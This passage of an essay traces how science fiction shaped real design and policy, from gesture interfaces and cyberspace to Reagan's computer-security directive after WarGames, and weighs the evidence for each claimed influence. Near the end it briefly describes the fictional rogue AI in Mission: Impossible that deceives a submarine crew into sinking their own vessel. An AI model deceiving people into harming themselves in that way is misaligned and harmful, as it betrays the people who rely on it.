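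*Minority Report* gave critics of predictive policing a ready comparison, but it did not provide a design for real systems. The film's police rely on three mutants who see the future, which its makers meant as a warning. Real systems look for patterns in crime data. PredPol, a company that sold such software, had a section on its website explaining why its product was not like the film.

Technology journalists did much to spread the belief that *Minority Report* "came true". Glenhaber and Sridharan found that *Wired* magazine published more than 200 articles between 2002 and 2020 comparing new technologies to the film, including one about a winery's control system. Roughly every two years it ran another piece on what the film had got right. Writers seldom mentioned the police jetpacks or the batons that make people vomit, and one remembered a chip in Tom Cruise's body that is not in the film.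 Companies encouraged the comparison. For example, a Microsoft manager promised that a new product would "feel like Minority Report".

Many of these articles rely on the same loose resemblance, and some began as marketing. The study covers only *Wired* articles that used the film's title, so it can show how journalists used the comparison but not how often they wrote about gesture control or predictive policing without it. It does note that *Wired*'s articles on racial bias in predictive policing tended not to mention the film, while those that did mention it focused on privacy and free will.

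### An interface designed for the camera

The gestural interface is also the clearest case of a film or television design that disappoints in use. A *Wired* reviewer tried an office system built on the Leap Motion, a sensor that tracks individual fingers, and thought it looked impressive but that nobody would want to "wave their hands around at work all day".

The trouble is mostly mechanical. An adult's arm weighs about 3.5 kilograms, and when it is stretched out its centre of mass lies about 0.3 metres from the shoulder. The load on the joint is then

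3.5 kg × 9.8 m/s² × 0.3 m ≈ 10 newton-metres

which is like holding a full one-litre bottle on the end of a metre-long stick. A mouse user rests the same arm on a desk. Engineers had met this problem with upright touchscreens decades earlier and called it "gorilla arm".

The strain does not show on film, because the detective works for only a few minutes on screen and the editor can cut whenever the actor gets tired. Large movements also look good on camera, and a transparent screen lets the audience see the actor's face. The handshake scene answered the investors' doubts about sensitivity, but fatigue, which the audience could not feel, was the fault that mattered in offices.

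Borrowing gestures from films makes more sense for presenting to an audience than for working alone, when nobody else needs to understand the movements. One group of researchers proposed it for people presenting three-dimensional images, reasoning that film-makers have to invent gestures that viewers understand at once.

Designers who copy fictional machines can also miss the moral warnings that came with them. Bleecker (2025), a designer who has written about fictional prototypes, complains that dystopian films have become an accidental design manual, and that people copy the seductive look of *Minority Report* while ignoring its message.

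### Cyberspace and the metaverse inside companies

Among novels, William Gibson's *Neuromancer* has the best-documented link to real designs. Its characters plug themselves into "cyberspace", a shared world of data. On 1 September 1988, Walker, the founder of the design-software company Autodesk, used Gibson's word in an internal paper proposing that the company develop cyberspace systems (Walker, 1988).

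Autodesk registered "cyberspace" as a trademark. John Perry Barlow's first-hand account, EFF's *Virtual Reality and the Pioneers of Cyberspace*, says that an irritated William Gibson responded by applying to register the name of Eric Gullichsen, the Autodesk programmer responsible.

But the technical case in Walker's paper rested on existing machines. He attached articles on head-mounted displays, including one by a NASA group that he credited with building the first modern cyberspace system. According to *Situating Cyberspace*, Gibson knew nothing about NASA's work when he wrote the novel. The hardware and the fiction therefore developed separately, and engineers connected them later.

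*Neuromancer* seems to have contributed a name and a sense of common purpose. *A De Facto Anti-Standard for Cyberspace* (2021), a repost of an Autodesk text from about four years after Walker's paper, recalls that hackers had discussed something like cyberspace for years. *Doing it Directly*, an early paper on designing virtual worlds, agrees that the idea was not new but says the field began to take shape only after the novel. The book was useless as a specification. Gibson's "deck", which *The Emerging Technology of Cyberspace* describes as small enough to fit in a drawer, feeds the virtual world straight into the user's nervous system. Autodesk released a kit for virtual-reality developers in early 1993, but in Walker's view it had by then long since lost its chance to own the market.

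Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash* (1992) introduced the word "metaverse" for a virtual world that people enter as animated figures. The evidence that it influenced real designs consists mostly of developers' remarks. Philip Rosedale, who founded the company behind the virtual world Second Life, has said that the novel inspired him but that he was already thinking about such a world when his wife gave him the book. Michael Abrash, a programmer on the game *Quake* and later chief scientist at the headset maker Oculus, wrote in 2012 that the novel had made him see how close networked three-dimensional worlds were. Like the rocket pioneers, he was describing why he took up the problem.

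In October 2021 Facebook, which owned Oculus, renamed itself Meta. Mark Zuckerberg's letter announcing the change is built around "metaverse", Neal Stephenson's word from *Snow Crash*, but it does not name the novel, and Stephenson said he had had no contact with the company about it. Stephenson had also thought he invented the use of "avatar" for a user's figure, but he acknowledged that an online world called Habitat was already using the word that way.

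### *Her* and OpenAI's voice assistant

In Spike Jonze's film *Her* (2013), a lonely man falls in love with a computer assistant voiced by Scarlett Johansson. On 13 May 2024 OpenAI demonstrated a version of ChatGPT that held fluent spoken conversations, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, posted the single word "her". Altman had already praised the film for foreseeing how people would use AI.

A week later Johansson said that Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice the system and that she had refused. He had approached her agent again two days before the demonstration. She and many listeners thought one of the voices, called Sky, sounded very much like hers. OpenAI withdrew Sky but denied imitating her, and Altman said the company had cast another actress before contacting Johansson. Records that OpenAI gave *The Washington Post* supported his account of the timing, and OpenAI had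 not requested a voice like hers in the casting notice.

No published product document names *Her* as a model for the assistant. Taken alone, Altman's post could be an executive's marketing joke. His offers to Johansson are stronger evidence, because he made the first one eight months before the launch and OpenAI does not dispute that he made it. They suggest that he wanted to associate the assistant with the film, but they don't show that engineers based the conversational design on it. Apple had put a talking assistant, Siri, on its phones in 2011, and Jonze has traced his idea to a chatbot he tried years before making the film.

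### How often researchers cite science fiction

To look beyond individual cases, the information scientist Philipp Jordan, with Mubin and other colleagues, searched 5,812 papers from the main proceedings of CHI, the leading conference on human-computer interaction (*Exploring the Referral and Usage of Science-Fiction in HCI Literature*, 2018). Only 83 papers, or 1.4%, used the term "science fiction" or a variant of it. In 31 of those the mention was trivial, as when a paper on film recommendations listed it as a genre.

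Of the remaining 52 papers, 16 were about design theory, 10 about robots and AI, 9 about new ways of controlling computers, 9 about visions of the future and 8 about altering the human body. Papers on new controls that mention science fiction make up about 0.15% of the total. Most of the 52 date from 2010 or later, but the team did not adjust for the conference's growth.

In *A Meta-Study and Content Analysis of Science Fiction in Computer Science Research*, Jordan (2019) searched a much larger engineering library of about 4.85 million records. Fewer than one in a thousand contained the phrase "science fiction". He then read a random sample of 500 computer science publications that did, and 76% of them used it only once. *Star Trek* came up in 28 of the 500, *Minority Report* in 12, *Neuromancer* in 10 and *Snow Crash* in 6.

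Of the 500 publications, only 126, or 25%, introduced an idea as coming from science fiction. Jordan overstates the case in concluding that 331, or 66%, referred to science fiction for inspiration or innovation. That total also includes 70 that mentioned it as an example of something far-fetched and 135 that described a fictional idea becoming real, which is often just a way to open a paper. Two readers separately classified a quarter of the sample, and they agreed only well enough for tentative conclusions.

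The searches would have missed a paper that named *Star Trek* without calling it science fiction. Researchers may also leave out influences that seem frivolous. Jordan and colleagues suspect that the printed references reflect only a fraction of the real inspiration, but counting citations cannot test this.

The CHI search did turn up one unusually clear link. In 2008 Niklas Elmqvist and three colleagues presented a way of viewing large maps and diagrams that folds the space between two distant regions so that both appear side by side. They wrote in the paper that the technique was inspired by Frank Herbert's novel *Dune* (1965), in which starships travel by folding space. They named it Mélange, after the drug that makes such travel possible.

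## WarGames and American computer security law

In the film *WarGames* (1983), a teenager looking for unreleased computer games dials into the computer that runs America's nuclear missiles and nearly starts a world war. Ronald Reagan watched it the day after it opened. Fifteen months later he signed the first presidential directive on computer security, and within another month he signed the first federal law against breaking into computers. Kevin Bankston, a technology and privacy lawyer, says in MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity* that no other film or text has had a more direct effect on American policy in this field.

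He may be right, but only some of the steps between the film and the policy are documented. The evidence for the others is what people remembered decades later.

### What the experts told the screenwriters

Lawrence Lasker got the initial idea for WarGames from a documentary about Stephen Hawking. He wanted to write about a brilliant, badly behaved boy who becomes a great scientist's protégé. A film-making colleague then told him and his co-writer, Walter Parkes, that people were connecting computers over ordinary telephone lines. Neither had known this, and Lasker says it gave them their plot.

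Lasker lived near the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works for the Defense Department, and met the computer scientist Willis Ware there. Ware had published a warning about connected computers in 1967. As Kalat summarises it in *Nervous System*, a network is only as secure as its least secure part, so anyone who gets into an unclassified machine may be able to reach the secret ones.

The writers wanted to know whether an outsider could reach the computers of NORAD, the command that watches for missile attacks. By Lasker's account, Ware dismissed the official assurances as "a load of malarkey", because staff often left a connection open so they could work from home at the weekend. The boy in the film uses a method that came from a hacker named David Scott Lewis, who had his computer dial one number after another until another computer answered.

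Lasker and Lewis were recalling these events long afterwards, but their memories matter less than usual here because the results are visible in the film. Ware's paper appeared sixteen years before the film, so there is little doubt that the idea passed from specialists to the screenwriters. The writers had their teenage character discover a weakness that specialists already knew about.

David Kirby uses the term "the WarGames effect" for cases in which experts help make a frightening film so that people will act on a danger. In *Threshold*, by contrast, Robert Jarvik wanted viewers to welcome his artificial heart. Ware fits Kirby's pattern only loosely, because Lasker sought him out and nothing suggests that Ware expected his advice to reach a president.

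### The screening and the question

The film reached Reagan through a family friendship. As a boy, Lasker had met the Reagans when they came to dinner with his parents, an actress and a film producer. Lasker recalls that shortly before the film opened, he saw Nancy Reagan in a motorcade on the Santa Monica freeway, called her office the next day and arranged a showing at Camp David.

The White House's official log, *The Daily Diary of President Ronald Reagan* (1983), confirms that the Reagans watched *WarGames* on Saturday 4 June. It was their third film in three nights, after *Return of the Jedi* and *The Star Chamber*. Nobody seems to have traced any change in the courts to *The Star Chamber*, a thriller about judges who arrange the killing of freed criminals.

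Mark Weinberg, an assistant press secretary who was in the room, remembers that everyone was quiet at the end until Nancy Reagan asked, "Could that really happen?" Weinberg understood her to mean the computer malfunction that nearly causes a nuclear war, not the break-in. The president's doctor answered that it could and that he had done it himself, but he was talking about a scene in which the boy uses the ring from a drinks can to get a free call from a payphone.

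According to the journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), Reagan brought the film up again at a White House meeting the following Wednesday, 8 June. He retold the plot at length, then asked General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether anyone could really do this. Vessey promised to look into it, and a week later he told the president that "the problem is much worse than you think".

The White House's *Briefing Papers for President's Scheduled Appointments* (1983) confirm the setting of Kaplan's account and make the people he places there plausible. They describe a meeting with congressional leaders that morning and list Vessey as a participant. The meeting was held to report on an economic summit and preview a new American position in arms talks with the Soviet Union. Sixteen members of Congress came, and it lasted about 45 minutes. But officials wrote the agenda before the meeting,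 so it can't show whether the president strayed from the subject.

In his diary, Reagan (1983, *Diary Entry*) mentioned the meeting, a visit from the Philadelphia basketball team and the taping of a television concert, but not the film or any task for Vessey. He sometimes recorded such things, and that October he wrote down his reaction to another film, *The Day After*. One short entry is weak evidence that the exchange never happened, but it suggests that the question seemed less important to Reagan that day than it does in later accounts.

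Weinberg agrees that Reagan mentioned the film to members of Congress. Vessey's widely quoted reply is much harder to confirm. It seems to rest entirely on what insiders told Kaplan more than thirty years later.

Weinberg also denies that any film changed Reagan's mind about nuclear weapons or the Soviet Union, saying that the president watched films for entertainment. As a former press officer, Weinberg had an obvious reason to defend Reagan against the charge that movies shaped his policies. But his denial concerns nuclear policy, on which Reagan already had firm views, and does not extend to computer security, on which Reagan had no known views before WarGames.

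### From the question to the directive

Vessey's staff passed the question to Donald Latham, an assistant secretary of defense. He had worked at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. Kaplan reports that Latham answered quickly. He probably had little to investigate because, according to Kalat, people inside the NSA had been warning of such break-ins for some time. If Kaplan's account is right, the film led the president to ask a question his officials had long been able to answer.

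Kaplan says the question set off a series of memos and working groups, which ended when Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145 (NSDD-145) on 17 September 1984. Part of the drafting record survives in CIA files, and the officials who wrote it gave a more mundane reason for the work.

An early draft of the directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), has a CIA cover sheet dated 7 September 1983. In it, a CIA official explained that Ken deGraffenreid, of the National Security Council staff, had convened a small group to rewrite PD-24, President Carter's 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August, nearly twelve weeks after Reagan's question, and worked from a draft the NSA had prepared. The official worried that the White House might issue the directive without properly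 consulting the agencies, as it had with NSDD-97, another telecommunications directive, but didn't mention the film or Reagan's question.

The White House was therefore already revising its telecommunications policy, which would have given officials a reason to reopen Carter's directive, PD-24, even if Reagan had not seen *WarGames*. The draft's new element was computers. According to a CIA critique of the draft, PD-24 had mainly aimed to protect messages sent by microwave link and had not specifically dealt with computers. If the film changed anything in the text, it was probably the addition of computers.

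But the drafters nearly dropped the addition. CIA (1983) correspondence shows that the agency's deputy director persuaded them to go back to communications alone. By February 1984 the NSA had written a new version that put computers in again, and a CIA official complained that it contained "all the things we were against". If the president had asked for the disputed clause, its defenders would usually have said so, but nobody does in these papers. The papers are incomplete and censored, and they come from the agency that wanted the clause removed, so the omission isn't conclusive. Still, it fits better with an NSA plan that Reagan's question may have helped along than with an order from Reagan.

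The finished directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), opens with advances in microelectronics and the merging of computers with telecommunications. Its main concern is foreign intelligence services, followed by terrorists and criminals. In a late draft with the same title, officials proposed to begin with computers connected to telecommunications networks. The boy in the film exploits that weakness, but anyone extending a telecommunications policy would also naturally start there.

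The officials didn't take up the film's main warning, against letting machines make nuclear decisions, and the directive doesn't cover missile launches. General James Hartinger, the commander of NORAD, had told the screenwriters that he loved this message because the Defense Department kept pressing him to speed things up by taking people out of the process. Lewis believes the film led both superpowers to disconnect weapons systems and put more humans in charge, but he offers no document to support this.

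### Congress and the teenagers from Milwaukee

Congress had been examining computer crime for about ten years when the film opened. The House Judiciary Committee's *Federal Computer Systems Protection Act* (1984) is the transcript of a subcommittee hearing on the bill of that name, held on 23 September 1982, more than eight months before the premiere. Congress did not pass the bill.

In the summer of 1983, the FBI identified the 414s, a group of young men from Milwaukee who had named themselves after their area code. They had used home computers and telephone lines to get into dozens of systems, including one at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. *Attacks on computers*, a conference paper from Los Alamos, counts six computer crime bills in the House in 1983 and several days of hearings on the 414s and others like them. One bill, for small businesses, had a hearing on 14 July, according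 to the House Small Business Committee's *Small Business Computer Crime Prevention Act, H.R. 3075* (1983).

The film and the arrests came so close together that their effects are almost impossible to separate. Reporters covering the 414s had a hit film to compare them to, and legislators who had seen the film now had proof that teenagers really did break into computers. Either one alone would probably have had less effect.

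Legislators watched clips from *WarGames* at hearings on whether the country needed a law against hacking, Bankston writes in New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* (2018). The House report on the bill that became the 1984 law described the film's scenes of automatic dialling as realistic. This is stronger evidence of the film's influence than anything on the presidential side, because the people making the decision named the film in the official record. However, the fact that a home computer could dial numbers until another machine answered, as in those scenes, doesn't mean it could have started a war.

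The subcommittee that studied computer security most closely, led by Kansas Democrat Dan Glickman, held three days of hearings in September and October 1983. It published its findings as the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Computer and Communications Security and Privacy* (1984). The members noted that the media kept focusing on "computer hackers", while the greatest threat remained "personnel who are authorized to access" the systems. They asked for a national commission, better training, and stricter clearance for federal workers who handled sensitive data.

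The House passed a computer crime bill, H.R. 5616, on 24 July 1984. According to Justice Department testimony in 1985, parts of it went into the Comprehensive Crime Control Act, which Reagan signed on 12 October 1984, and became section 1030 of the federal criminal code. The new offences covered classified defence and foreign-policy information, financial and credit records, and computers run for the government. The law did not cover the first hack in *WarGames*, in which the boy changes his grades on his school's computer.

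Congress widened section 1030 two years later in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is still the main American law on hacking. The act added offences for computer fraud, damaging data and trading in passwords. The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), cited a survey by the American Bar Association and a break-in by the 414s. For some offences, Congress also replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" to avoid punishing people who stumbled into somebody else's files. The same problem arises in the film, whose hero thinks he has reached a games company's computer.

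### What the film can explain

The film probably affected the timing. A bill that got a hearing in 1982 did not pass, but Congress enacted a law sixteen months after the premiere. This is weak evidence, though, because the 414s appeared between the hearing and the law, and because the computer provisions were part of a large crime package that Congress wanted for other reasons.

Laws passed elsewhere give a rough check on the film's influence. Florida passed a computer crime law in 1978, five years before *WarGames* came out. The film reached Britain in 1983, but Parliament didn't pass the Computer Misuse Act until 1990, after the courts had thrown out the convictions of two men who had broken into a commercial message service. The film was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for legislators to act. A reasonable guess is that it brought the American law forward by months, or perhaps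 by a year or two.

The claim that the film drew policymakers' attention to computer security is easier to believe. Ware had been warning about connected computers since 1967, but he had not gotten a president to ask about them. Bankston describes a loop in which the Defense Department ignored Ware, Ware advised two screenwriters, and Reagan then brought the same warning back to the Defense Department. If the Vessey story is true, the film clearly helped set the policy agenda. It also depended on luck, because few screenwriters have access to the First Lady's office.

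The best-documented effect of *WarGames* is on the imagery of hacking. Hackers named dialling numbers in sequence "war dialing" after the film. Bankston also credits it with the popular image of the hacker as a lone young man, which he thinks misleads people as often as it helps them. Glickman's subcommittee had already encountered a version of this problem, as the public worried about clever outsiders and paid too little attention to dishonest employees.

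### Who should guard the computers

Officials who accepted that the danger was real still disagreed about which agency should deal with it. Kaplan says Latham wrote the NSA into the directive because no other federal agency could both break into computers and secure them. The late draft made the NSA's director "National Manager" for the security of the government's telecommunications and computers, with power to review standards and budgets across the departments.

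This was a large change from Carter's directive, under which the NSA had been one of ten equal members of a committee and the Commerce Department had looked after unclassified information unrelated to national security. The CIA (1984) warned that the NSA would now have "a predominant role". In the CIA's *Comparison of Proposed NSDD with PD-24*, officials asked whether a military agency could legally take responsibility for American citizens' privacy and whether departments would lose the right to buy their own word processors. The CIA was partly protecting its own authority, but legislators later raised some of the same objections.

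In the late draft, the government would encourage and assist private companies to protect their systems, and the NSA could not examine another department's facilities without permission. Kaplan therefore overstates the case when he writes that Latham's language would have placed every computer in America, including business and personal machines, under the NSA's watch. The NSA's reach did extend into civilian government, however. In October 1986 a committee created by the directive issued the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986), which took the system well beyond military secrets.

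GAO's *The Potential Impact of National Security Decision Directive 145 on Civil Agencies* (1985), written by Congress's own auditors, called the directive "a positive step" that broadly followed the recommendations of Glickman's subcommittee. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, thought that an agency limited to spying on foreigners should have no part in the daily lives of Americans. Kaplan credits him with H.R. 145, the bill that reversed the policy, though Glickman introduced it. GAO's *The Computer Security Act of 1987* (February 1987) told Congress that the directive already served much of the bill's purpose; the remaining difference was who would be in charge.

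Congress passed the Computer Security Act later that year. It gave the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, the job of setting security standards for unclassified federal computers and left the NSA with military and classified systems. On 5 July 1990 President George H. W. Bush signed a revised directive that confined the NSA's authority to national security systems.

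## Presidents and ministers who acted after a film or novel

In October 1983, four months after he watched *WarGames*, Ronald Reagan saw *The Day After*, a much grimmer film about nuclear war. Its director, Nicholas Meyer, has said for years that it helped bring about the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. People tell similar stories about Bill Clinton and Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event*, the former British health secretary Matt Hancock and *Contagion*, and Joe Biden and *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*. We can be fairly sure that each man knew the work, but it is harder to establish what his government was already doing before he read or watched it.

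### What Reagan wrote about *The Day After*

The television film *The Day After* shows a nuclear attack on Kansas City and the slow deaths of survivors in nearby Lawrence, Kansas. Overpeck (2012), in *‘Remember! it's Only a Movie!’*, traces the idea to Brandon Stoddard, an ABC executive who had just seen a thriller about an accident at a nuclear power plant. The film-makers did without the Defense Department's help because the department wanted the script to blame the Soviet Union for the war. About 100 million Americans watched the broadcast on 20 November 1983.

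Ronald Reagan watched a tape of *The Day After*, a television film about nuclear war, at Camp David on 10 October 1983. He wrote in his diary that day that it was "very effective & left me greatly depressed". People who credit the film with changing his mind often stop quoting there. Reagan added that he didn't know whether it would help the "anti nukes", and that his own reaction was that America must do all it could "to have a deterrent" and make sure there was never a nuclear war. He took the film as a reason to continue the policy he already had.

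The entry is very good evidence because the person making the decisions wrote it on the same day. That applies to both halves of the entry, and the second half is hard to reconcile with the claim that the film converted him.

On 18 November, two days before the broadcast, Reagan still called the film "anti-nuke" propaganda. He noted that George Shultz, his secretary of state, would appear on ABC straight after it, and that the administration would "take it over" and say it showed "why we must keep on doing what we're doing". Hänni (2016), in *A chance for a propaganda coup?*, found that officials avoided attacking the film in public and worked with private conservative groups to use it in support of a strong deterrent and arms control talks. According to Gizmodo's *Reagan Thought This 1983 Nuclear Apocalypse Movie Validated His Nuclear Policy*, Shultz told viewers the film showed that "nuclear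 war is simply not acceptable", which he described as the basis of American policy for decades.

### Nicholas Meyer and the telegram

Nicholas Meyer, who directed *The Day After*, has gone further, claiming that the film sent Reagan into "such a tailspin" that he signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (quoted in JoBlo's *Did 1983’s The Day After prevent a nuclear war?*). Under the treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Meyer had hoped the film would help deny Reagan a second term, but Reagan won 49 states in 1984. Asked about this in Television Academy's *Forty Years After*, Meyer replied that he had done something better by changing Reagan's mind.

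Meyer's best-known evidence is a telegram that he said came from the Reagan administration. In 2003 he told the Lawrence Journal-World, for *Fallout from 'The Day After'*, that it arrived when Reagan signed the treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev at Reykjavik in 1986. It read, "Don't think your movie didn't have any part of this, because it did."

But the two leaders left Reykjavik without an agreement. They signed the treaty at the White House on 8 December 1987 (Gassert, Geiger and Wentker, *The Reward of a Thing Well Done Is to Have Done It*). Over about seven years of retelling, people came to name Reagan himself as the sender of the telegram. In a 2010 interview, Meyer said that the telegram was a myth and that the sentiment came from a letter a friend had written to him.

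Meyer also cites Edmund Morris, Reagan's official biographer, in The Outline's *World Dispatch* and elsewhere. According to Meyer, Morris said the only time he saw Reagan "flip out" was after the film. Morris became the official biographer in 1985, two years after the screening at Camp David, so he was presumably relying on the diary or on other people's accounts. If so, his remark adds little to the diary.

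Reagan had said on the radio in April 1982, eighteen months before he watched the film, that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", which is a further problem for the idea that the film persuaded him of this. Meyer has a point about some of the president's appointees, though it was Reagan who signed the treaty. Overpeck quotes Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, who thought that everyone would survive a nuclear war if there were enough shovels to dig shelters.

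People still repeat the story. In August 2026 a Jewish World Review contributor promoting a new film wrote that Reagan had changed his views on whether a nuclear war was winnable after watching *The Day After*.

### Why Reagan changed his tone

Reagan did start to talk differently. In March 1983 he called the Soviet Union an "evil empire", but in January 1984 he gave a televised speech about dialogue, in which he imagined an ordinary Soviet couple and an ordinary American couple sheltering from the rain together. The political scientist Beth Fischer named this change the "Reagan reversal". American Foreign Relations' *Cold War Termination* lists *The Day After* among the events she thinks led to it, along with the Soviet shooting down of a Korean airliner.

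David Craig, who has written a book on the film, goes further. *How a TV Show Changed the Cold War* (Craig, 2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including the film, "led to a stark reversal in Reagan's rhetoric and policy". Craig points to a briefing on nuclear war that Reagan received soon after seeing the film, and quotes Reagan calling it a sobering experience and comparing it to the ABC movie.

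That passage combines two texts written years apart. Reagan wrote "a most sobering experience" in his diary on 18 November 1983, but the comparison with the film comes from his 1990 memoir, *An American Life*. The diary entry mentions the film and the briefing within a few lines of each other but does not connect them. The memoir is decent evidence that the film stayed with him, but much weaker evidence that he had it in mind when he changed his approach to Moscow.

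Craig also says that Reagan was already a nuclear abolitionist and that his staff kept this quiet. If so, the film may have made him keener to act on that belief. That effect is plausible, but smaller than Craig's title implies.

The historian Luc-André Brunet is more cautious. In *'Can anybody hear us?'* (Brunet and Fryers, 2023), a conversation with a film scholar, he calls it "an exaggeration" to say that the film changed the course of the Cold War. He sees the film mainly as a reflection of the mood of the time, though also as "one factor among many" behind Reagan's change. Reagan's diary and other historians' work point to several other factors, some of which are better supported by evidence than the film's influence.

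On 18 November the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs took Reagan through the complete American plan for a nuclear attack. The briefing clearly shook him. But he also wrote in his diary that the chiefs had been working on the plan for two years, because he had asked for it in October 1981. The film did not cause the briefing, though it may have helped him picture what the numbers meant.

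From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer. Nate Jones, whose book is discussed in *The Conversation*, argues that the Soviet Union put nuclear forces on high alert and that an American general, Leonard Perroots, may have prevented a war by not responding. Miles (2020) disagrees in *The War Scare That Wasn't*. He found that the Soviet intelligence programme that supposedly set off the panic was far from operational, and that Warsaw Pact observers watched the exercise calmly.

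Reagan's change of tone depended less on whether the Soviets nearly attacked than on whether he believed they were frightened, and a week after Able Archer ended, he did believe it. The 18 November entry also describes a talk with Shultz about opening new channels to Moscow. Reagan thought the Soviets were "so paranoid about being attacked" that America ought to tell them nobody intended to do it. This is the closest these entries come to a change of heart, and the reason he gives is Soviet fear. He doesn't mention the exercise, so he may have got the idea somewhere else.

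**Allies and protesters.** European governments agreed in 1979 to take new American missiles only if Washington also offered talks, and they kept pressing for those talks. Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, argues that American officials listened to critics of the arms race. The movement was already large before anyone saw the film. About a million people gathered in Central Park in June 1982, by Brunet's figure, and Overpeck cites polls from that year in which as many as eight in ten Americans supported a nuclear weapons freeze. Overpeck concludes that the film drew many people into the debate but had little effect on opinion about a freeze.

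Reagan proposed the core of the INF Treaty in November 1981, nearly two years before he saw *The Day After*. He offered to cancel the new American intermediate-range missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. The Soviets refused, and the talks collapsed after the Americans began deploying their missiles, days after the film was broadcast. In early February 1987, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev still told American visitors that a deal on these missiles had to come in a "package" with long-range weapons and missile defence, according to documents from the National Security Archive (2019). Gorbachev dropped that condition at the end of the month, and the two sides signed the treaty in December.

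The date of the treaty is therefore hard to explain by a film that Reagan had seen four years earlier. Reagan probably didn't need much persuading, because the terms were very close to his own offer of 1981. Someone defending Meyer could still argue that Gorbachev needed a willing American president and that the film helped to make Reagan willing, which may be partly true.

### Clinton and *The Cobra Event*

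Richard Preston's novel *The Cobra Event* (1997) is about a scientist who releases an engineered virus in New York. In *Germs*, a review of a book about biological weapons, Crowley writes that at a 1997 gathering in Hilton Head, a molecular biologist urged Bill Clinton to read the novel, and that it frightened Clinton enough that he began urging others to read it.

TIME quotes the terrorism scholar Martha Crenshaw, who wrote in 2006 that Clinton met scientists and Cabinet members in April 1998 "as a result of having read" the novel. In May he announced a national stockpile of vaccines and antibiotics, and Congress funded it that autumn.

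Unusually, the story also dates from the time of the events. A satirical cartoon, *Ted Rall for May 01, 1998* (Rall, 1998), mocked a president who found a thriller more frightening than a memo. The cartoon is poor evidence of what the White House said, but its date shows that nobody invented the connection years later. In November, MIT Technology Review's *Science-Fiction Policy* (1998) repeated the story, citing an August *New York Times* account, and called the new spending an exaggerated response to a work of fiction.

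However, Clinton's government had been working on the problem for years, independently of Preston's book. In March 1995 a Japanese sect released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway, and that June Clinton signed a directive on terrorism that covered chemical and biological weapons. In 1996 Congress paid to train city emergency crews for such attacks. In December 1997 the Pentagon announced that it would vaccinate all its troops against anthrax.

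Clinton dated his own interest even earlier. In The American Presidency Project's *Interview With Judith Miller and William J. Broad* (1999), he says that his national security adviser, Sandy Berger, had teased him about raising the subject six years before, which would be 1993, when nobody around him had thought about it. A president has an obvious motive to appear far-sighted, so the 1995 directive is better evidence.

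The novel also gave an unrealistic picture of the threat. According to TIME, experts quickly rejected the idea that a virus like Preston's could exist. A stockpile of existing medicines would be little use against a newly engineered virus. Officials instead prepared for known diseases such as anthrax and smallpox. Preston seems to have made Clinton ask for a plan sooner, and perhaps a bigger one, but the scientists at the April meeting had far more influence on its contents.

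### Hancock and *Contagion*

On 3 February 2021 Britain's health secretary, Matt Hancock, told the radio station LBC that Steven Soderbergh's film *Contagion* (2011) had taught him how fierce the demand for a vaccine would be. In the film, the authorities draw birth dates to decide who gets the first doses. Hancock said this had encouraged him to order enough for everyone and to decide early who would be vaccinated first. Grafton-Green (2021), in *Matt Hancock tells LBC how film Contagion alerted him*, also quotes him as saying he "wouldn't say that film is my primary source of advice". Later that day he told another broadcaster that he had consulted numerous sources, according to The New European.

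Hancock told this anecdote when Britain's vaccination programme was going extremely well and he wanted credit for it. Sky News had just quoted an unnamed former adviser who remembered Hancock repeatedly referring to the end of the film. This second account gives his some support, although the adviser was also looking back.

The decision it might explain is the order for the Oxford vaccine. Hancock overruled advisers who wanted 30 million doses and bought 100 million, according to ITV News' *Covid* (2021). But he didn't need a film to get to that number:

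53 million adults × 2 doses = 106 million doses

The government had also set up a vaccine taskforce in April 2020, a month before it announced the Oxford deal. According to BBC News' *Covid*, its total orders reached 407 million doses of several vaccines. That is nearly eight doses for every adult. It bought so many because nobody knew which vaccines would work, whereas the scientists in *Contagion* find one vaccine and it works. Canada ordered even more doses per person, and no minister there seems to have credited a film.

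*Contagion* may have made Hancock more stubborn when his advisers suggested a smaller order, though official files would not show this. Bush (2021), in *Contagion helped Matt Hancock out of trouble*, suspects that the film was mostly useful to Hancock afterwards, because praising it let him avoid drawing attention to failures elsewhere in government. The film's scientific adviser, Ian Lipkin, has said that its makers hoped to help prevent a pandemic, but Hancock seems to have drawn on it only after one had begun.

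### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

Joe Biden watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* (2023) one weekend at Camp David. In the film, a rogue AI called the Entity tricks a submarine's crew into sinking their own vessel. Biden signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. The same day, the Associated Press quoted his deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, who had watched the film with him, as saying that if Biden hadn't already been worried about AI, he "saw plenty more to worry about".

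The dates make it nearly certain that Biden was worried about AI before he saw the Tom Cruise film, and Reed's remark allows for this. Reed did not say that the film led Biden to regulate AI, though many people retold the story that way. The White House had published a blueprint for an AI bill of rights in October 2022. Biden's vice president met the heads of the leading AI companies in May 2023, and Biden met AI researchers in San Francisco in June. The film opened in American cinemas on 12 July. Nine days later, the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies and said it was already developing an executive order.

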